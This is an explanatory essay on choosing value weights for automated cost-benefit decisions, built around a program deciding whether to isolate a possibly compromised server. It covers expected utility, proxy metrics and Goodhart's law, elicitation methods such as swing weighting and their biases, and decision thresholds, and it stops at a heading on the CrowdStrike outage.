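# Setting value weights for automated cost-benefit decisions, and the risks of optimising proxy metrics

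## What an automated cost-benefit decision needs

In an automated cost-benefit decision, a computer program chooses between actions by comparing their good and bad effects. A route planner does this when it weighs travel time against tolls. The stakes are higher for a program that guards a computer network, because it can shut down a machine that people need or leave an intruder inside that machine.

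The comparison needs two kinds of numbers, forecasts and value weights. Experience can show that a forecast, such as the probability that an intruder is at work, is wrong. For example, if a detector gives each of a thousand alerts a ten per cent chance of being real, about a hundred of them should turn out to be real. Value weights state how much one effect counts against another, such as an hour of lost service against a leaked customer record. Somebody has to choose these weights, or choose a procedure that produces them, because the right values can't be found in log files.

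### One alert, two options

For example, a program might monitor a company's network. A detector raises an alert because one server, which handles orders and stores customer records, has started sending data to an address it has never contacted. The program can isolate the server, cutting its network connections until someone has inspected it, or it can wait. An intruder may be copying the records, or a routine software update may explain the traffic. Two options and two possible causes give four outcomes.

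| | An intruder is on the server | The traffic is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Some hours of downtime, and the leak stops | Some hours of downtime for nothing (a false alarm) |
| Wait | No downtime, and records leak (a miss) | Nothing lost |

An attribute is a feature of an outcome that someone cares about. This example has two, hours of downtime and number of records leaked, so two numbers describe each outcome. The program also needs a probability for each outcome under each option, and a value weight for each attribute.

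The usual rule for putting these parts together is expected utility. Its slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which for an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* stands for an outcome and *e* for the evidence, meaning the alert and whatever else the program has on record. P(*o* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the program takes action *a* in the light of that evidence. U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, a single number for how good or bad it is, and the sign Σ says to add up the products over all outcomes. For the server, the utility could be

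U(*o*) = −(*w*₁ × hours of downtime + *w*₂ × records leaked)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the value weights and the minus sign is there because both attributes are losses. This formula, weights included, is the program's objective function. With nothing but losses in it, the highest expected utility is the same thing as the smallest expected loss.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice. Doubling both weights doubles every utility, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, and adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the ranking either. Decision theorists therefore say that a utility function is unique "up to positive affine transformations". Neth relies on this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* when he asks how much one must believe about value to use such a model at all. One can therefore set *w*₁ to 1 and read *w*₂ as the number of hours of downtime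 the company would accept to save one record.

The rule depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real incident. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, list them in *One-Off Decisions*, a section of their textbook: the agent knows which actions it can carry out, a probability distribution describes the effects of each, and utilities of outcomes express the agent's preferences. But an engineer might think of a third option, such as blocking only the suspicious address. She might also wait ten minutes and look again, which a one-off decision does not allow for. Writing the utility as a sum, with one term for each attribute, also assumes what the textbook's *Preferences and Utility* calls additive independence. In the server example, this means that the harm from an hour of downtime does not depend on how many records have leaked. The formula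 above also assumes that the tenth hour of downtime is exactly as bad as the first.

Expected utility is also a theory of how people should choose, and they often choose differently. In prospect theory, a psychological account of actual choices, people judge outcomes as changes from their current situation and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. In *Preferences and Utility*, in the second edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth write that the evidence favours prospect theory as a predictor of human decisions, but that a better match to human choices does not make a theory the best one for an artificial agent. A program built on the expected utility formula is therefore not meant to copy the engineer on duty, and a disagreement between them does not by itself show which is wrong.

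### Why a program cannot leave the weights out

An engineer who handles the alert herself can decide without stating an exchange rate between downtime and records. She checks the server, phones the sales team, and remembers that the accounts close tonight, which can affect her decision even though nobody had listed it as an attribute. A program can take into account only what its code, settings or training included before the alert arrived.

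A fixed rule, such as isolating the server whenever the detector's score passes 80, implicitly sets a trade-off between downtime and leaked records, even if designers chose it to avoid setting weights. Raising the cut-off to 90 would save some hours of service but let more records leak. A rule never to interrupt the order system also implies weights, because it treats an hour of downtime as worse than any number of leaked records.

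A formula in lecture slides by Bruda (2023) includes such a rate. It scores an option as −(noise × 10⁴) − cost − (deaths × 10¹²), with noise measured as the number of people who suffer from it and cost in dollars, so sparing one person the noise is worth $10,000. The slides give two options with the same death rate. One costs $4.6 billion and disturbs 20,000 people, and the other costs $4.2 billion and disturbs 70,000. The quieter option costs $400 million more and spares 50,000 people. That is $8,000 per person, less than the $10,000 limit, so the formula selects it. If a committee chose the cheaper option without discussing what quiet is worth, and the options differed only in noise and cost, its choice would still imply that it valued quiet at no more than $8,000 per person. One choice gives only a bound on the rate, and many choices narrow it. A rule can also be inconsistent, implying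 one rate for today's alert and another for tomorrow's. No single set of weights then describes the rule, though each choice still trades some of one thing for some of another.

An effect that the formula omits has weight zero. If the server's utility leaves out leaked records, the program will always wait, because isolation then adds downtime and has no counted benefit. If it leaves out downtime instead, the program will isolate the server at every alert that has any chance of being real. People would soon notice an omission that large, but a smaller one can stay in the formula for years. For example, isolation may warn the intruder, who then moves to another machine before anyone learns how he got in. Counting hours of downtime and records leaked from this server does not capture that harm. *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026), a talk for students,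 uses Google Maps as an everyday example. The user enters a start, a destination, a mode of transport and a few preferences such as avoiding tolls, and gets a handful of routes chosen to keep the estimated time low. She can't ask for the most scenic route, or for one that does not pass her mother's house.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), Poole and Mackworth argue that decision makers who don't openly trade money against lives tend to undervalue the lives. Their example is earthquake safety in public schools. A severe earthquake during school hours might kill many pupils. Engineers can estimate the probability of an earthquake at a given place and the probability that a given building collapses with children inside. Spending money on the building lowers the probability of collapse, so whoever sets the budget is trading money against children's lives.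 Many decision makers are reluctant to make that trade openly, and some people think it is wrong to put a price on certain things at all.

A budget implies some value for the lives at stake, because a school board that declines a repair has treated the reduction in risk as worth less than the repair. It is less certain that the implied value tends to be too low, since that is a claim about how people behave and the textbook gives no data for it. The claim is plausible, because the cost of the repair appears in this year's accounts, while the deaths aren't recorded anywhere until they happen. But a board could also make the opposite error. After seeing a school collapse on the news, it might spend money on concrete that would have saved more children at road crossings. An explicit weight makes either mistake easier to find, because one can vary it and see whether the decision changes, which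 is called sensitivity analysis. If every weight that anyone in the company would defend leads to the same choice between isolating and waiting, there is little reason to keep debating that choice.

Explicit weights also cause problems. Health services in several countries compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, which values a year of healthy life at 1 and death at 0, with other states of health usually in between. When asked, sighted people tend to give a year of blindness a low value. Poole and Mackworth point out that this implies that blind people are valued less than sighted people. Some blind people find the number offensive, and they can object to it only because someone published it.

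Weights also reflect someone's values. According to the textbook's second edition, when a company sells a diagnostic program to a doctor, the advice might reflect the values of the company, the doctor, the patient or society at large, and these can differ considerably. In the server example, downtime hurts the sales team, a leak hurts the customers, and the security staff who configure the program get the blame for either. If nobody asks whose values should count, the staff's settings or the vendor's defaults determine whose values the program follows. Poole and Mackworth call the choice of values "a major non-technical challenge", and their example of a sewage plant shows why a vote does not settle it. The people who live next to the plant want the least smelly system, but they are outnumbered by taxpayers elsewhere who want the cheapest.

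### True objectives and proxies

According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the expected-utility rule gives the best average performance if the utility function correctly reflects the measure people will use to judge the program. Much of the difficulty with automated decisions lies in meeting that condition.

The true objective is what the people responsible want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the company, it might be to keep serving customers for years, at a bearable cost, while keeping their data private. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a program optimises instead. In the model that Neth discusses, the true utility function depends on every feature of the world that matters and may be far too complicated to state. The model assumes there is a correct way to trade these features off against each other, but this may not hold. If the sales team and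 the customers want different things, there may be no single true objective. Using a proxy is not a mistake in itself, because the server program could not choose at all without one. Neth grants that proxies let people decide when the true values are too complicated to measure.

He distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from the true objective. A subset proxy, as he calls it, omits some of the objective's attributes. In his example, someone cares about happiness and beauty but maximises only happiness because beauty is hard to measure. The server formula is a subset proxy if the company cares about anything besides downtime and records.

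A proxy may instead include every attribute but get the weights wrong. A designer who does not know the right weights might simply add the attributes up, but this is not neutral, because the weights then depend on the units. An unweighted sum of hours of downtime and records treats one hour as equal to one record, and logging the downtime in minutes makes the same downtime count sixty times as much.

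Lastly, a proxy may share no attribute with the goal and merely rise and fall with it. Poole and Mackworth's textbook mentions student ratings as a stand-in for teachers' effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly. The number of alerts a security program closes in a day is also a correlated proxy. Closed alerts have no value to the company in themselves, but managers care about them because well-defended networks have tended to have short alert queues.

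How to fix a proxy depends on its type. If an attribute is missing, the formula needs a new term. If a weight is wrong, it needs a new number. If the proxy is merely correlated with the objective, it may need replacing. Telling these types apart takes some judgement. Neth treats the number of steps a person walks as one of the factors that make up health, but a doctor could equally call it a sign of health rather than a part of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems about when maximising a proxy lowers the true objective.

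### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central banking blog. To control inflation, central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the quantity of money, which they thought they could manage. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

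At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it as a means of control. He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, according to his entry, which also gives reasons why it held up. People affected by a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target want to report success, which can lead them to overlook the manipulation. A teaching text from Lancaster University illustrates the original wording with a government that hopes to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Rings are associated with weddings, and weddings with children, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the restriction is likely to break the pattern and leave the birth rate unchanged.

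The version of the law that most people quote came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded Hoskin's version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination performance. The more everyone expects students to get a good class of degree, the less anyone can learn from the degree about a particular student.

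Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, and Strathern's is about how useful one of them is as a measure. Neither claims that the thing people care about gets worse. Strathern's students may learn as much as they ever did while their degrees become less informative about them. Writers on AI usually mean something stronger. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people using a metric that can improve a system to such an extent that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Goodhart's wording gives the company reason to expect that the count of closed alerts will become a less reliable measure of network safety once the server program works to raise that count. Manheim and Garrabrant's account adds that there may come a point at which every further alert the program closes makes the network less safe.

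## How value weights are elicited and combined

The server program needs an exchange rate between hours of downtime and leaked records, which people at the company have to supply. Decision analysts, who help organisations with choices like this, have several methods of asking people for such rates, a process they call elicitation.

### The additive value function

Most of these methods fill in the same formula. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes it as

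v(*a*) = Σ *k*ᵢ × vᵢ(*a*)

Here *a* is an option and vᵢ(*a*) is its score on attribute *i*, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. If downtime can range from 0 to 10 hours, an option with 4 hours of downtime scores 0.6. The weights *k*ᵢ usually add up to 1. The earlier server formula used weights per hour and per record, but in this formula each weight covers the whole range of an attribute, so the weight of a single hour is the downtime weight divided by 10.

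Adding up scores is valid only if the attributes meet certain independence conditions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard textbook. When outcomes are certain, the main condition is mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines this as trade-offs among any subset of the attributes not depending on the levels of the others. If the company would accept an hour of downtime to save 2,500 records when the repair costs $1,000, it must accept the same exchange when the repair costs $50,000. With three or more attributes, and some technical assumptions, this condition is enough for a sum to rank the options correctly. With only two, there is no third attribute that could affect the trade-off, so a sum also requires a further consistency condition.

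Uncertain outcomes require the stronger condition of additive independence, which does not hold when one machine can back up another. Suppose the order system runs on two machines, either of which can carry the whole load, and the attributes are the hours of downtime on each. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both machines fail for a day or neither does. In another, it decides which machine fails while the other keeps running. Each machine has a 50 per cent chance of failing in both gambles, so a weighted sum gives them the same score. The company would much prefer the second, because customers would notice nothing. A program using the weighted sum would assign the same penalty to isolating one machine whether or not the other was already down. The analyst can add a term that multiplies the two downtimes, which requires eliciting another weight, or replace both attributes with the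 number of hours in which no orders go through.

People's judgements can also depart from a weighted sum. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked participants how willing they would be to take a new COVID-19 vaccine, varying its price, risk of side effects and effectiveness. He rejected the additive model in favour of one that gives extra weight to whichever attribute is least favourable.

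### Three ways of asking

Swing weighting starts from the worst case. For example, an incident might cause between 0 and 10 hours of downtime and leak between 0 and 100,000 records. An analyst asks the company's head of security to imagine an incident with 10 hours of downtime and 100,000 leaked records, and then asks which she would rather reduce to zero. She chooses the records, so that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points she would give the swing from 10 hours of downtime to none, and she says 25. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives a weight of 0.8 for records and 0.2 for downtime.

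The weight of 0.2 covers ten hours of downtime, so each hour has a weight of 0.02. The weight of 0.8 covers 100,000 leaked records, so each record has a weight of 0.000008. One hour of downtime is therefore as bad as 2,500 leaked records. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element of the whole method.

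Her answer of 25 means that one improvement matters a quarter as much as another, so it is a judgement about the size of a difference. Preferential independence concerns only which option she prefers, so it gives no meaning to "a quarter as much". *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning the accompanying assumptions about strength of preference.

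The trade-off method uses comparisons instead of ratings. The analyst describes two incidents, one with ten hours of downtime and no leak, and the other with a leak but no downtime. He changes the size of the leak until the respondent finds the two equally bad. If she settles on 25,000 records, one hour of downtime is as bad as 2,500 leaked records. Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that getting weights from such an answer requires measuring or assuming how utility changes along each scale. The calculation here assumes that harm increases linearly, so the 25,000th leaked record is as bad as the first. If most of the harm comes from the news coverage that a leak of any size attracts, the same answer implies different weights.

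The standard gamble adds probability. The head of security compares an incident that is sure to happen, with ten hours of downtime and no leak, with a gamble that leads to no harm with probability *p* and otherwise to the worst case on both attributes. The analyst varies *p* until the head of security has no preference. If no harm has utility 1 and the worst case has utility 0, the gamble has an expected utility of *p*, so the sure incident also has utility *p*. In the additive model, that incident scores 1 for records and 0 for downtime, so *p* is the weight on records. An answer of 0.8 would agree with her swing ratings.

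Comparing a second gamble with a guaranteed incident that has the full leak and no downtime gives the weight on downtime, which should be 0.2. If the two answers do not add up to 1, a weighted sum is the wrong formula for her utilities. For the two redundant machines, each answer would be close to 1, because losing either machine alone does almost no harm.

The standard gamble also captures her attitude to risk, which matters for a program that acts on probabilities. But people find it hard to answer questions about gambles consistently. Baron writes that they tend to treat all probabilities between zero and one as more alike than they are, which distorts the weights. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) tested five methods, including swing weighting, in two experiments and reported that methods with the same theoretical basis yield different weights.

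### Why importance scores need ranges

Suppose the company moves most of its data elsewhere, leaving only 1,000 records on the server. An engineer updates the scale so that 1,000 leaked records is the worst case, but leaves the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. Each leaked record now has a weight of 0.8 divided by 1,000, a hundred times as much as before, and one hour of downtime counts the same as 25 leaked records.

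The program will behave differently, even though nobody at the company has changed her mind about downtime or privacy. For example, if an alert comes in and two hours of downtime would certainly prevent a leak of 600 records, the program waits at the old rate, because two hours are worth 5,000 records. At the new rate they are worth 50, so it isolates the server. To keep the old rate, the engineer has to reduce the points for the swing on records in proportion to its range, from 100 to 1. With downtime at 25 points, the weights become about 0.04 for records and 0.96 for downtime.

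A statement such as "customer data is four times as important as uptime" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much data and how much uptime. A settings page that asks managers to rate confidentiality and availability from 1 to 10 has the same defect, because a given pair of ratings is compatible with any exchange rate between the two.

Monat illustrates the error with a car purchase. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores price so that this $200 range covers the full scale, and keeps the same weights, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points out of 10. The most expensive car gets 0.3, although it is the best on everything except price. Correcting fully for the narrow range would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily.

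### How well people answer

In experiments, people adjust their weights for attribute ranges much less than the theory requires. Researchers measure this adjustment with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if a weight changes exactly as it should when the range changes and 0 if it does not change at all. Monat's review gives an average of 0.34 for von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 study, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, with values from 0.17 to 0.75. A later study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same average.

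How much a weight responds to an attribute's range depends heavily on how people are asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared three methods in two experiments. According to Baron, participants weighed job offers with starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000. The holiday allowance ran from 10 to 20 days for some judgements and from 5 to 25, twice the range, for others. When people rated importance, the weight on holidays hardly responded, with an index of 0.12. The index was 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Even an index of 0.62 may be too low to change a decision. In Monat's car example, it would leave the weight on price at about 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win by roughly 5.1 points to 4.9.

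One explanation is that people already have a range in mind when they rate importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, and found that they were unwilling to revise their weights when the set of options changed slightly. Monat concludes that analysts should let people keep their importance weights, and should fix each scale by the best and worst levels they can imagine. That could help, but the difficulty then is matching the ends of each scale to the range each person had in mind.

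Monat is also too pessimistic about one part of the evidence. He lists among the failures six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no effect of range. Baron reports that participants rated whole options, such as a purchase with a given price and travel time. The exchange rate per unit that he inferred from their ratings mostly stayed the same when the range changed, as it should.

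Insensitivity to amounts also appears when people state prices. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, who asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. One device cut the risk of injury by 4 in 100,000 and another by 12 in 100,000. People offered only about 20 per cent more for the second, although it prevented three times as many injuries. The price per injury calculated from the first device would therefore be two and a half times as high as from the second.

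The way an analyst lists the attributes introduces another error. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, which they split into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when the researchers described it in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods, but it was somewhat weaker when people judged whole options than when they weighted attributes one at a time.

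*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. For example, downtime starts at a half when the only other attribute is leaked records, but at a quarter when the analyst splits leaked records into names, passwords and card numbers. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* instead suggests that people's answers mostly reflect the rank order of the attributes, and that the rest of the effect comes from rescaling the weights to a fixed total. Under either explanation, group averages need careful interpretation, because Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, showed that averages over many people tend towards even weights and may describe no individual.

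Interested parties can deliberately add criteria that overlap with those already on the list. Purshouse and McAlister (2013), in *Multi-objective Optimisation for Social Cost Benefit Analysis*, illustrate this with a story about an island tribe, based on their experience of advising decision makers. The analysts want to judge a new forge by its cost and by how well it feeds the tribe. The hunters insist on adding the number of animals killed, and the gatherers then demand an entry for crops harvested, so the same food is counted twice. In a company, the network team could ask for "failed logins" and "support calls" to be included alongside downtime, so that the same outage is counted three times.

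Better questions can reduce some of these errors. Baron and Greene found that people were more sensitive to amounts when they had to name both sides of an exchange themselves, for example a tax increase and a loss of parkland that would be equally bad. Analysts can also show people where their answers conflict and ask them to make the answers consistent. In a study of health values by Baron and colleagues, participants did not seriously object to this, and different methods then agreed more often. Consistent answers may still be wrong, but they give the program one exchange rate instead of several.

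### Whether equal weights are good enough

If eliciting weights is unreliable, an engineer might prefer to weight everything equally. The best-known support for this is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. It compares expert judges' predictions with weighted sums of the same information, some using weights fitted statistically to past cases and others using equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

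| What they predicted | Judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison and better than the fitted weights in three out of four. The exception was the study with the most data, which had 861 patients for 11 test scores. The grade predictions had only 90 students for 10 variables. Dawes writes that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights. With fewer cases, the fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample.

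Equal weights do well partly because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to agree. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of .80. Dawes adds that each variable must first be on a standard scale, and that the agreement seems to hold only if the variables are not negatively correlated.

The second condition usually fails when someone has to choose. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) notes that nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse than another in every way. Each remaining option is better than its rivals on some attributes and worse on others, which makes the attributes negatively correlated. For example, an admissions committee doesn't need weights to accept an applicant with high test scores and high grades, but it does need them to compare applicants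 who have only one of the two.

Two sets of weights can also produce closely correlated scores for a list of options but rank different options first. Stillwell and Edwards (1979) show this in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* with eight imaginary cars, four of which remain after they remove the inferior ones. A buyer whose true weights on four attributes are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 should pick the third car, which scores 78.7. Equal weights would lead him to pick the second, which scores 65.1 on his true weights, a loss of 17.3 per cent. Yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is .90, which would count as excellent in a study of prediction.

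Dawes's own example of a policy decision has the same weakness. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city accepted the resulting bullet. It was better than the old one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, so comparing the two required no weights.

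McClelland found that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weights on stopping power and injury, and choosing among those three requires the true weights. For someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7, the bullet that equal weights select has only 65 per cent of the value of the best one. The server program also needs the true weights, because neither isolating nor waiting is better on both attributes.

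A simple compromise is to ask only for the order of importance. In the rank-sum method, the top attribute of *n* gets *n* points, the next *n* − 1, and so on, and the analyst divides each score by the total. For the Denver bullets, McClelland calculates that rank weights keep at least 88 per cent of the best value if the order is right. Reversing the order can lose much more. Someone who puts 0.6 on stopping power when the true weight is 0.4 keeps only 64 per cent. *Decision quality using ranked attribute weights* (1996) tested three formulas based on ranks and found all of them surprisingly good at picking the best option. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated ratings that contained random errors. Weights from judged ratios did better than rank weights, or equally well when the errors were large, and both did much better than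 equal weights in every case.

For the server, with its original ranges, equal weights make one hour of downtime worth 10,000 records. Rank weights make it worth 5,000, and the head of security's answers gave 2,500. However, the simulations modelled errors as random. A systematic error, such as ignoring the range, can put the attributes in the wrong order, and rank weights don't protect against that.

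### Goods without a common measure

All these methods assume that the head of security has an exchange rate to report. Some philosophers hold that certain goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them both. A standard argument for this relies on a small improvement to one of two options. Suppose she cannot say whether ten hours of downtime is worse than a leak of 25,000 medical records. If she thought them equally bad, cutting the outage by five minutes would make it the lesser evil. But even after that cut, she still cannot say which is worse. So for her neither is worse and they are not equal, which two numbers cannot represent, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

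A defender of weights can answer that the decision maker does have a trade-off rate but knows it only roughly, just as someone may not be able to tell which of two distant hills is higher. The publisher's description of Keeney and Raiffa's book uses the phrase "incommensurable objectives", which seems to mean goods with no ready-made common unit, such as money and health. Keeney and Raiffa hold that a confused decision maker can still work out the trade-offs by examining her feelings systematically. They accept that her answers may conflict, but expect that she will usually feel less sure of some than of others and can revise those.

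The more practical reply is that choices reveal an exchange rate between values, whether or not the designers believe those values can be measured on a common scale. The cut-off on the detector's score revealed one. Governments use the same reasoning when they set a price on a year of healthy life, as do researchers who infer value weights from the choices of language models.

But a person's revealed rate may change with the product and the way the question is asked. Baron asked 53 people about buying a compact-disc player or a television set from shops that differed in price and distance. Asked how much they would pay to cut a 90-minute trip to 30 minutes, they valued an hour at an average of $15.68 for the disc player and $29.44 for the television, which cost three times as much. Asked how long they would travel to save money on the television, they gave answers that implied as much as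 $76.02 an hour. The hour of travel is the same in each case, so at most one of these figures can be what it is worth to them.

A choice does not prove that the chooser thought one outcome better. Someone who cannot compare two options may still have to take one, and may pick the first on the list. Even if a person's choices imply a consistent rate of exchange between two goods, that rate may come from a tight budget or a vendor's default, and the person might reject it on seeing it. So the fact that an automated system will trade one good for another does not show that the goods have a common measure, or that the rate it uses is justified.

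A company that takes the objection seriously can give the program a range of rates instead of a single one, such as 500 to 10,000 records per hour of downtime. If an hour of downtime would certainly stop a leak of 50,000 records, isolating the server is better at every rate in the range. If it would save only 100 records, waiting is better at every rate. For a leak of 2,000 records, isolating is better at rates below 2,000 and waiting is better at rates above it, so the company needs another way to decide what the program should do.

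## Small certain costs and rare large losses

For most alerts, the probability that an intruder is on the server is small. Once the company has chosen its value weights, the program can calculate the decision threshold, which is the probability of an intruder above which isolating the server is worth its cost.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose isolating the server costs *c*, whether or not an intruder is there, and prevents a loss *L* if one is. If the probability of an intruder is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Isolating is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, so

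threshold = *c* / *L*

Computer scientists often write the threshold another way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table like the one for the server alert, with a cost in each cell. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The two are equal at

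threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The first formula includes the cost *c* of a correct isolation, while the second treats it as zero. Under the first, a miss is therefore worse than a correct isolation by *L* − *c*, and entering that difference as the cost of a miss in the second formula gives *c* / *L* again. The second formula applies unchanged if the company would have to take an infected server offline anyway, because isolating it then adds no downtime. The thresholds are almost identical when the loss is 500 times the cost of acting (0.2 and 0.1996 per cent), but they are 33 and 25 per cent when the loss is only three times the cost.

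Elkan warns that it is easy to fill in the table inconsistently. A published table for bank loans gives a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. He objects that the bank has the same money after refusing an applicant whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. This mistake distorts the bank's calculated losses but not its threshold, because under either table the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Double counting does more damage, because the company halves its threshold if it records a prevented leak both as a gain from isolating and as a loss from waiting.

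The threshold can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. A standard learning method, which aims for accuracy, in effect uses a threshold of 50 per cent for both.

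For the server, suppose we measure loss in hours of downtime and isolation takes one hour, so *c* = 1. The head of security's rate is 2,500 records per hour of downtime, so an intruder who could reach 1.25 million records threatens a loss of 500 hours. The threshold is then 0.2 per cent. If an alert has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 hours, less than the one hour lost by isolating, so the program leaves the server alone. If the intruder could reach 12.5 million records, *L* is 5,000 and the threshold is 0.02 per cent. Waiting then has an expected loss of 5 hours, so the program isolates the server at every such alert.

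### When small costs add up

Suppose a thousand of these alerts arrive every day. On average one is real, so a thousand isolations appear to cost 1,000 and prevent a loss of 5,000. But if the order system runs on 40 servers, it has only 960 server-hours in a day, fewer than a thousand one-hour isolations would use. The cost of 1 was right for a single isolation with 39 other servers carrying the load, but not for isolations that leave the company unable to take orders. If a whole day without orders costs 20,000, the isolations cost four times as much as they save.

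The company needs to compare whole policies, such as isolating at every alert or only at the most suspicious ones, rather than apply the threshold to each alert separately. If it can spare 50 server-hours a day without customers noticing, the program should use them on the 50 alerts with the highest expected loss. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) makes the related point that the cost per error in automated decisions generally can rise as an organisation becomes more prominent and its mistakes attract attention, or fall as users get used to errors. In security, however, staff who are used to false alarms may ignore a real one.

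Small costs can also add up across people. Phishing is fraud that uses fake messages and websites to steal passwords, and security experts have long told users to guard against it by reading web addresses carefully. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) calculated that if each of 180 million American adults online spent a minute a day on this, it would cost $15.9 billion a year, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage. He estimated annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, so following the advice would cost about 265 times as much as all the losses it could prevent, and even one second a day would cost more than those losses.

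A minute a day costs each user about $88 a year. With Herley's figure of 0.37 per cent of users falling victim annually, the $60 million comes to about $90 per victim. Under the threshold formula, with *c* as 88 and *L* as 90, the advice is worth following only for someone who is almost certain to become a victim. Herley thinks experts overlook this because they talk about worst cases, and at that victimisation rate the worst case is 270 times as bad as the average one.

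His loss estimate leaves out the time victims spend sorting out their accounts and what banks spend on supporting them. Losses were also lower because some users were already taking care. But even if the true loss were a hundred times as large, a minute of everyone's time each day would still be worth more than that loss.

His claim about certificate warnings, which browsers show when a website can't prove its identity, is weaker. He knew of no user whom such a warning had saved, but he notes that attackers avoid using certificates because that could trigger a warning. The warnings may therefore prevent some attacks that nobody can count.

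### The CrowdStrike outage

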